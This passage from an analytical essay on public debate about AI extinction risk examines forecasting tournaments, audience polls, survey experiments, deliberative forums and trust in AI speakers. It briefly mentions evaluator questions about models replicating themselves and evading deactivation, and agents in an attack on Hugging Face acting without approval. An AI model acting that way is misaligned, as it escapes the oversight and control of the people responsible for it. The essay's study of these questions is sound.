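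Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects like hydrogen prices and carbon capture, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Participants who forecast the near term well were as worried about the long term as those who forecast it badly. That comparison covers every subject. Someone might reasonably care only about accuracy on AI, but four AI questions are too few to rank anyone by. The record therefore doesn't yet show which group's beliefs about extinction fit the evidence better.

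Most of the cruxes from the 2023 study have a deadline of 2030. FRI doesn't appear to have published an answer to any of the main ones or surveyed the 22 participants again, and no participant seems to have said publicly that a crux changed their mind. Some events have been relevant to the questions without settling them. The attack on Hugging Face showed agents doing things that nobody had approved, but the answer to the METR question is yes only if evaluators conclude that models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Neel Nanda, one of the five alignment researchers in the concerned group's best crux, has since put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, but this doesn't show whether his estimate has halved.

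Fast progress in mathematics would do little to settle the dispute. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's would end at 20 per cent.

### Who was missing

This dispute was between forecasters and safety researchers, so it provides little direct evidence about critics and insiders. Unlike a superforecaster, an executive at a frontier lab has shares in the company and access to unpublished test results. The shares might make the executive less willing to change position, or the results might make them more persuasive. The only contribution from a frontier lab that the study mentions is the session with a DeepMind specialist, who was there to answer the sceptics' questions about AI risk. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI*, a post on the Effective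 Altruism Forum, proposed a joint project closer to the public argument, between a leading safety researcher and someone who didn't think the existential risk was substantial. It pointed out that the labs were building as fast as they could, as if they thought the risk was much lower than safety researchers did.

FRI may also have affected the result by choosing participants who disagreed strongly, which left out people in the middle who might have been easier to persuade. Open Philanthropy paid for the study and suggested concerned participants, and the sceptics got most of the extra reading and expert sessions. If these arrangements favoured the concerned side, the effect was tiny, since the sceptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points.

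Eleven people per group is too few to rank most of the cruxes reliably, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Some answers were also unstable. FRI asked twice about a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. The median concerned participant would have raised their estimate to 37 per cent in the ten-minute version and lowered it to 17 per cent in the hour-long version. The wording may have differed slightly, and some people may have reasoned the second time that a small disaster would frighten governments into acting. But someone who saw only one version would have drawn the opposite conclusion from someone who saw only the other.

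The finding that participants didn't converge is firmer than the ranking because it doesn't depend on ten-minute answers. The participants were unusually patient, FRI paid them to cooperate, and they had no audience to please. Debaters on a stage have far less time and more to lose by conceding a point, so they will probably converge even less.

### Whether a single number hides ignorance

The two groups may also have meant different things by their probabilities. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines that you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *Belief* in a star (the strength of the evidence for it) is 1/6. At least two are blank, so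 its *Plausibility* (what remains after the evidence against it) is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers adding up to one: their certainty that catastrophe will happen (*C*), their certainty that it won't (*N*), and their ignorance. The probability is then *C*/(*C* + *N*). He applies this to the medians with which FRI's groups started, 0.1 and 25 per cent:

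| Group | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

In this hypothetical case, the groups see the same evidence for catastrophe, and their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 only because the sceptics see much more evidence against it. The concerned group's probability would also be sensitive to small changes. If its certainty that catastrophe won't happen fell from 0.0015 to 0.0005, its probability would double to 50 per cent.

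Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn himself thinks that their arguments suggest a real difference in Belief as well. Still, he is right that the single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, which listeners would want to know. A speaker who says 25 per cent because he has studied a specific danger should affect an audience differently from one who says it because he has almost no idea. Lohn proposes asking two further questions, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. An interviewer could ask both questions of any guest who offers a P(doom).

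The method has its own problems when it is used to combine several experts' judgements. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If the rest of their judgement is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 per cent. If the rest is belief that it won't happen, the combined figure is 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the rule. He admits that the rules can give strange results and that the new numbers are as hard to verify as the old ones. A legislator who learned that catastrophe had a Belief of 0.05 per cent and a Plausibility of 99.85 per cent would know that experts were ignorant, but not what to do about it. FRI's researchers have nevertheless moved closer to his position. Lohn notes that their article in Risk Analysis called for giving more weight to such alternatives.

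### AI as a go-between

FRI's procedure took a lot of work. Its staff moderated about 35 hour-long calls and sifted some 250 ideas to find a question that would close about a twentieth of the gap. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explored whether AI could help opposing scientists design joint tests, using a dispute in psychology about how strongly members of minorities stand out to other people. Philip Tetlock, who worked on both of FRI's studies, co-wrote the paper.

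If AI can do some of a moderator's work, many more pairs of opponents could try to find a test they both accept, including critics and insiders who would never give up 80 hours. The psychologists' dispute was a much easier case, however, because researchers can test perception in a laboratory. Critics might also object to an AI moderator built by a frontier lab, so the two sides would first have to agree on which system to use.

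## What listeners conclude after hearing the arguments

The Forecasting Research Institute's participants barely changed one another's minds, but Mill thought a debate could still help bystanders who heard both sides. Researchers have studied such bystanders by polling the audience at a talk, randomly assigning people different messages, and bringing citizens together to question experts.

A listener is *moved* if her opinion changes, and *better informed* if she knows more relevant facts afterwards. She is *better calibrated* if her probabilities come closer to how often things happen. When a listener is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the events she considers 70 per cent likely occur. The test of proportion requires calibration, which neither of the other changes guarantees. A frightening film can move her without informing her, and a lecture of carefully selected facts can inform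 her but leave her worse calibrated.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at a public book event at Harvard University. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He presented his case for about 13 minutes and took questions from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for about 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

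About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both polls. Among those 89, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most of them (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, so someone who went from 59 to 61 per cent would appear to have moved 20 points.

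| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, and no self-described expert moved up. Reasonable listeners would show much the same pattern, because someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change her mind when she hears it again. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. A listener who felt she had learned a lot from the talk may have understated how much she knew beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

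Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards the newcomers were the most worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments Kestin raised, such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. If that is right, the newcomers may have become too worried. However, only two experts changed their answers, so the evidence for this is very weak.

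### Why the Harvard survey shows persuasion and not accuracy

The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the wording of the *Statement on AI Risk*, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If some of them left because Soares hadn't convinced them, the results overstate his effect.

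No opposing speaker took part. Kestin raised objections he had gathered from colleagues, but nobody on stage was there to defend them after Soares replied. The exchange therefore failed the test of standing as Mill would have understood it. Soares also co-wrote the paper that measured how persuasive he was. He and Kestin acknowledge that the audience was self-selected, that it heard only one perspective, and that people may have felt pressure to report more worry.

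The question's premise was that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". A listener who expected governments to intervene could answer 70 per cent and still have a much lower overall P(doom), so the audience's figures aren't comparable with most of the figures speakers give in public.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift, based only on the 35 people who changed their answers. These changes are 3,734 times more probable if each person had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up than if up and down were equally likely. This is strong evidence that people moved up more than chance would explain, but the ratio would have been just as large if Soares had persuaded the same people of something false.

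The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 per cent, and newcomers' confidence rose most. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign of "belief updating", which it may be, but people persuaded by a bad argument also tend to feel more confident afterwards.

Whether the median listener became more accurate depends on the true probability of catastrophe, which is itself in dispute. The usual way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score of a 50 per cent forecast is 0.25 and that of a 70 per cent forecast is 0.49 − 0.4*q*. The move from 50 to 70 therefore improved the expected score if unimpeded development has more than a 60 per cent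 chance of ending in catastrophe, and worsened it if the chance is lower. Most AI researchers would put the chance below 60 per cent, though Soares would disagree with them.

Nobody tested how the same audience's views would have changed after an hour with Narayanan. If he had shifted newcomers' views as much as Soares did, but in the opposite direction, their final opinion would have depended mostly on which book event they attended. At the 2023 Munk debate in Toronto, where both sides spoke, the audience moved slightly away from the view that AI is an existential threat.

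### Whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Many critics of AI's present harms share the editors' worry. If they are right, every public warning about extinction makes listeners care less about biased software or lost jobs.

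In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

They assigned one group of participants to read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read five about present harms, another read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten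 years and how much it would matter.

The extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought present harms were more likely. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

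| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only the first effect in this table remained clearly significant after the correction. It goes against the distraction claim, because people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing present harm.

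The fall of 0.42 is consistent with the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment is the better guide because it was larger and every participant rated every statement. Based on its figures, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The title's "do not distract" is still a little stronger than the evidence, which rules out only a large effect of five headlines on people who answered questions about them straight afterwards.

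A rating scale also lets a participant give fraud and extinction ten out of ten each, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, but their main result depends on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between individuals' concerns and institutions' choices. It accepts the result about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide documented harms.

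That argument about institutions needs evidence of its own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version into steps: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. Each step is a causal claim that might be false. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case less talk of extinction would not have reduced the investment. A researcher could count hearings, grants and bills before and after the warnings of 2023, but would have trouble separating the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT.

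### What a packet of warnings changed

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people several pages to read, rather than a headline, and tested them on the content. They collected usable answers from 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most participants read neutral articles about language models or systems that recommend films and products. Some versions described the software in human terms, for instance as something that thinks, and others avoided such language.

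The remaining 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet, which contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and no opposing arguments. According to one passage, AI capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

The human terms made almost no difference to anyone's opinions, but after reading the warnings, people thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a change in opinion than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

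It is unclear whether the packet changed readers' views on the possibility of people losing control of AI, which is central to most arguments about extinction. The packet seems to have worsened readers' general opinion of AI without convincing them of its central claim, but with only 97 readers, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The result on safety testing is also weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so some of the change may come from the questions.

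These experiments vary the argument, while others keep it fixed and vary who makes it, which is relevant to trust. Hou and colleagues' study also includes no reply from an opponent, so it can show the effect of a warning alone but not how much of that effect would remain after a reply.

### Citizens who question experts

A *deliberative poll* is meant to measure what people conclude after hearing the arguments. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material, let them discuss it in small groups and question opposing experts, and survey them again. *Citizens' panels* and *citizens' assemblies* are usually smaller and last longer, and their members write recommendations.

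A recent European Union panel discussed AI only as one subject among many. About 150 randomly selected citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic life, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

In November 2025, Meta organised a poll with a Stanford University group whose director, James Fishkin, developed the polling method. The results, published in June (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026), provide a more detailed record. The 319 American participants discussed glasses with built-in AI in video calls run by an automated moderator and questioned panels of experts.

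Participants' opposition to the most intrusive version of the product, glasses that constantly monitor their surroundings and automatically select what to record, rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. Support fell only from 18.2 to 16.0 per cent, so nearly all the change came from people who had been undecided or had no opinion. Support for having no rules on using the glasses in public also fell, from 35.8 to 24.3 per cent, so the results did not all suit Meta.

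Yet the same people became more favourable to AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive effect on their lives rose from 38.2 to 47.2 per cent. Meta and Stanford have asked roughly this question in ten national samples since 2023, and the share rose in every one, from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Outside the forums, American opinion became less favourable. The share was 49.8 per cent at the start of the 2023 forum and 38.2 at the start of the 2025 forum, a drop larger than the rise either forum produced.

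An evening with a critic made people more afraid of AI, and events organised with a company made them like it more. The organisers needn't have cheated, because people who spend a day discussing what a product could do for them will think of uses for it. *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses Fishkin's lab, describes a controlled study by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues. Participants supported AI in decision-making more after learning about specific cases of it. They may have become better informed about those cases without learning anything about whether AI could escape human control.

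Polls like these have an advantage over the Harvard survey because the organisers also survey a control group that doesn't take part. For the 2023 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) had 1,545 participants in four countries and 1,108 people in control groups, to test whether the event caused any change in opinion. The 2026 report shows that its two groups were similar beforehand but doesn't give the control group's later answers, so readers can't tell how much opinion would have changed without the event. Even a perfect control group couldn't show whether the event changed people's minds for the better.

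### Who chose the experts and the questions

An advisory committee checked the briefing material for Meta's forum and supplied many of the experts. The report doesn't name the members or the experts, and doesn't say whether Meta's staff or any of its critics testified. Calling the panels "competing experts" doesn't show that each side stated its own case.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gave more detail about another poll that month, on AI agents. Its announcement, *People Shaping AI*, reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part, with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as partners. Academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, checked the briefing for balance, and some of them served as experts. This is a real safeguard, because they don't work for the companies. But the announcement mentions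 no one who warns of extinction, and it doesn't say whether company staff answered questions.

The partners also influenced the agenda. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the organisers said they would ask about questions the industry was considering as it developed agents. Two of these, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), were how people should use agents and what users find most valuable about them. Both assume that companies will build agents and people will use them. Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were open to using them for medical and financial tasks with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They could answer such questions thoughtfully without considering whether anyone should build the next, more capable agent.

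The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Critics like Gebru emphasise the harms of such algorithms. The lab left generative AI out of the discussion.

Panels that can choose their own priorities spread their attention widely. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists their 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, education, work, labelling human-made work, and responsible practices such as fighting cybercrime. The residents also wanted to limit AI's power to make decisions by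 itself. In a survey before the assembly, 63 per cent of 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but more were worried about hacking (81 per cent) and deepfakes (77 per cent).

Sixty Belgians chosen by lot heard speakers from universities and business and set priorities for AI over three weekends in early 2024. The nine messages in the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) cover subjects including jobs, monopolies, the environment and false information, but none concerns extinction. Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) found many of the messages close to the conclusions a British panel reached in November 2023.

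The Belgian citizens' report does not show whether informed citizens reject the extinction argument. They may have ranked it low after weighing it, or they may hardly have heard it. The report also includes an estimate, attributed to the International Monetary Fund, that 7 per cent of jobs would disappear. Over three weekends, the sixty participants could debate how to respond to that estimate, but they had no means of checking it.

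Drawing lots doesn't remove self-selection either. EPFL's organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and available to attend. Those volunteers were more often university-educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The organisers partly corrected this imbalance when they drew the final 40 participants, but they could not include people who never answered the letter.

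### What the participants learned

Meta's forum on glasses included a quiz, which is the best evidence on whether deliberation informs people.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What it means for a language model to hallucinate | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

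Participants learned the vocabulary but little about how the systems work, as the lab itself concluded. This gap matters more for arguments about extinction than for arguments about glasses that film people. People can decide whether they want strangers to film them without knowing how a model learns, but they need at least a rough idea of how it learns to judge LeCun's claim that engineers can build in a rule such as "obey humans", because a model acquires most of its behaviour from training, not from lines its makers write.

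Participants' opinions of the event can't replace a quiz. Eighty-seven per cent rated it valuable, but people may value a discussion because it was friendly or because the moderator gave them a turn to speak. One in five agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

### How to check whether listeners end up closer to the truth

Each design answers a different question, and none of them measured calibration.

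| Design | What it shows best | What it lacks for the test of proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard survey | Who moves after hearing a committed advocate | A typical audience, an opponent, a comparison group |
| Hoes and Gilardi | The effect of one message on worry about another risk | Replies from the other side, a later follow-up |
| Hou and colleagues | Which opinions a longer warning changes | Replies from the other side, a control group for the warnings |
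| Stanford's deliberative polls | What people think after discussion, and some of what they learn | Extinction as a subject, named experts from both sides |
| Swiss and Belgian panels | What citizens put first when they have time | A large sample, a way to check the experts' numbers |

One response is to treat deliberation as the standard. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) wanted to tell good influence from bad when chatbots change people's opinions. In Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, they propose that a chatbot's influence on a user should resemble that of a deliberative poll on the same topic. The idea would also work for human speakers. If people who questioned both Soares and an opponent for a weekend ended up near 70 per cent, his talk would look much better than if they ended up near 20. But this standard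 has every fault of the poll, including an agenda that the industry helped to write, and a fair procedure can still lead people to a false conclusion.

The pattern of changes may also indicate whether listeners weighed the arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discussions that change who agrees with whom from those that shift everyone's views equally. If a talk raises every listener's estimate by ten points, they disagree as much as before and may only have responded to the speaker's tone. If some listeners change sides and others don't, they are more likely to have weighed the arguments against what they already believed, though people can also change sides for bad reasons.

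The direct method is to ask listeners how likely certain events are in the near future. An organiser could ask an audience ten such questions before and after a debate, including whether outside evaluators will report a particular dangerous ability within a year. Suppose a listener raises her estimate for one event from 50 to 70 per cent. Her squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.09 if the event happens and rises to 0.49 if it doesn't. The average change over many listeners and questions would show whether the debate had made people more accurate. Organisers could also randomly assign people to hear the critic, the insider, both or neither, to find out whether hearing both sides improves accuracy more than hearing one.

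Such a test would still cover only the near future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, good near-term forecasters were as worried about the long term as bad ones, so a debate might improve an audience's forecasts for next year without bringing their P(doom) estimates any closer together. The test would at least penalise speakers on either side who persuade people of things that soon turn out to be false.

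Pressure for larger citizens' assemblies is growing. A University of Edinburgh report has recommended a permanent one for Britain (*Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a worldwide assembly to decide how fast frontier AI should advance, and insists that it be independent of both the labs and national governments. Independence would solve the problem of who sets the agenda, but the assembly would still need people from the labs to testify, because they know things about the newest models that nobody else does.

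## Whom people trust on AI risk, and whether declaring an interest helps

If a citizens' assembly calls frontier lab staff as witnesses, its members will have to decide how much to believe people whose employers profit from AI. Misplaced trust can make an exchange fail the test of proportion, because a listener may reject a true warning from someone she distrusts or accept false reassurance from someone she trusts.

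### Whom people expect to tell the truth

Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) covers whom people believe about AI, while most surveys on trust and AI cover who should be in charge of the technology. In October 2025 Edelman, a public relations firm, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries and asked how much they trusted various people "to tell you the truth about generative AI". The table gives the percentage who chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale.

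| | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone like me | 68 | 68 | 62 | 78 | 87 |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 53 | 60 | 55 | 72 | 87 |
| My chief executive (employees only) | 50 | 52 | 46 | 67 | 83 |
| Chief executives | 27 | 32 | 33 | 54 | 83 |
| Government leaders | 24 | 28 | 29 | 38 | not asked |

In the United States, about twice as many people trusted scientists or AI researchers as trusted chief executives. Even more people trusted "someone like me", although such a person has probably never seen the results of a safety test.

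The category "scientists or AI researchers" includes people on both sides of the dispute, such as Yoshua Bengio and a researcher employed by OpenAI. Edelman didn't ask about campaign groups in this survey. The nearest figures come from Edelman (2024), which asked people in 26 countries whom they trusted to tell the truth about new technologies in general. Scientists scored 74 per cent, a company's technical experts 66, representatives of non-governmental organisations 54, chief executives 51 and government leaders 45. On those figures, people trust campaigners only slightly more than chief executives, and among industry insiders they trust technical experts much more than chief executives.

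Individual executives do no better than executives as a group. In a 2026 poll of young people that TechSpot reported, 31 per cent trusted Sam Altman, 30 per cent Elon Musk, 29 per cent Mark Zuckerberg and 24 per cent Dario Amodei. Many respondents may not know who Amodei is, so his lower figure does not show that his warnings have reduced trust in him. Only 6 per cent of American adults used the chatbot made by his company, Anthropic, in early 2026, compared with 44 per cent for ChatGPT. Axios (2026) ranked Anthropic 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible American brands.

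### Whom people trust to act responsibly

The largest surveys measure trust in how institutions act. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. According to The Next Web (2026), 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

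In a survey for Anthropic (2026), YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, while 20 per cent trusted the federal government, 20 per cent international bodies and 43 per cent independent experts. The survey ran in November and December 2025. Anthropic has an obvious interest in what the public thinks of AI companies, but the result is unflattering to them, which makes it less likely that Anthropic published it to improve its own image.

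Neither question measures whether people would believe what a company says about a danger. Someone can think Anthropic tells the truth about its tests and still not want it to decide what everyone else must live with. A voter may also want the government to set the rules because it is accountable, yet doubt everything ministers claim about AI.

The ranking may have changed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an American survey that Zhang and Dafoe published in 2020. Respondents trusted university researchers and the military most to develop AI, and they trusted technology companies more than government institutions. In Anthropic's survey, the companies ranked below the government. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't by themselves establish that trust in companies fell, but Gallup (2026) also found that Americans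 had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the comparison. The average was 54 per cent, and Singapore's figure was 81 per cent. An official offering reassurance about AI would therefore face a much more trusting public in Singapore than in the United States.

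American opinion is also starting to divide by party. Axios found that Republicans scored OpenAI's reputation one point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that, after the White House changed hands, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. If this continues, listeners may infer a speaker's party from his opinion of AI. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions of scientists* reports that in other fields, scientists who warned about a politically charged risk sometimes changed how the audience saw both their politics and their credibility.

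### Experts and the public

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence against the idea that people distrust AI companies because they don't understand the technology. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, they surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts in the second half of 2024. They found the experts among authors and speakers at 21 conferences.

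Far more of the experts than of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years (56 per cent compared with 17 per cent). But similar shares of the two groups, 55 per cent of the experts and 59 per cent of the public, had little or no confidence in the companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

The type of employer made a larger difference than expertise. Sixty per cent of university experts lacked confidence in the companies, compared with a still notable 39 per cent of those in private business. The industry experts may have seen careful work that outsiders don't see. They may also think well of companies because companies pay them, or have gone into industry because they already thought well of it. McClain and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations, and they cover only the experts who replied.

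### Competence and honesty

A speaker may know the truth and hide it, or be sincere but mistaken. Surveys often use the word "trust" for confidence in both a speaker's honesty and his competence, which is a problem because the remedies differ. If listeners doubt an executive's honesty, he can let outsiders check his claims, but if they doubt his competence, proof that he believes what he says won't reassure them.

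In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked national samples of American adults to rate scientists on a five-point scale.

| | Competent | Trustworthy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scientists, February 2025 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 0.68 |
| Scientists in general, February 2025 | 3.91 | 3.56 | 0.35 |
| Climate scientists, November 2023 | 3.83 | 3.62 | 0.21 |

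Respondents rated AI scientists nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. AI scientists scored worst, at 2.33, on whether their work avoids unintended consequences. "Trustworthy" is a broader word than "honest", and respondents may have been thinking of either company staff or university professors. Still, competence doesn't seem to be the public's main doubt about the people who build AI.

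Other surveys had similar results. In Anthropic's poll, 75 per cent of Americans thought AI was at least as good as people at research, so most evidently think the companies can make powerful products. But in a forced-choice question from Edelman, 70 per cent of Americans expected business leaders to be less than fully honest with employees about job cuts caused by AI, compared with 69 per cent of people in Britain and 39 per cent in China.

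People probably trust "someone like me" to be honest and overlook that person's lack of knowledge. Doubts about legislators are often about how much they know. One university expert, judging by congressional hearings, told McClain and colleagues that members of Congress "don't understand it at all".

Competence also has two parts in this dispute, the ability to build a model and the ability to control it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used good questions for this, including whether respondents trusted the creators of language models to "put safety over profits" and whether they trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. But the study averaged the answers with those to a general question about trusting companies. Someone who thought the labs well-meaning but incapable would get the same score as someone who thought them capable but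 greedy, although the two would want to hear quite different things from an executive.

### The same warning from different speakers

Surveys record whom people say they trust. To test whether the speaker changes a warning's effect, a researcher could attribute the same warning about AI at random to a company, an academic, a former employee or a campaigner, and compare the results. No published study seems to have done exactly this. Several of the readings in Field's small experiment were by people from these groups, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, but each text was different, so any effect could have come from the argument rather than the speaker.

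The closest evidence comes from other subjects and is mixed. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles under different names. One article, which argued that atomic submarines were feasible, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across several topics, the net share of readers who moved towards the article's position was 23 per cent with a trusted source and about 7 per cent with a distrusted one. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument better than who had made it. Later researchers reproduced this delayed effect only under some conditions, such as when readers learned the source after reading the message.

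If the sleeper effect holds for AI, a listener who discounts an executive's reassurance during a debate may come to half believe it a month later. The same would apply to a warning from a campaigner she thought was exaggerating.

In a more recent experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read short policy arguments, including one against geoengineering. Some were told that an AI had written the text, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author. The labels didn't change how much the arguments persuaded them. Each text cited real evidence and quoted a named expert, so readers may have relied on those instead of the author. People who hear only a P(doom) have little besides the speaker to judge it by.

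In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 people false information with a warning label from a social media platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in the false information. The source mattered only among people who distrusted news organisations, for whom the AI's warnings worked best. By analogy, a warning from a former OpenAI employee might work best on people who distrust both the companies and the campaigners, but this would need testing.

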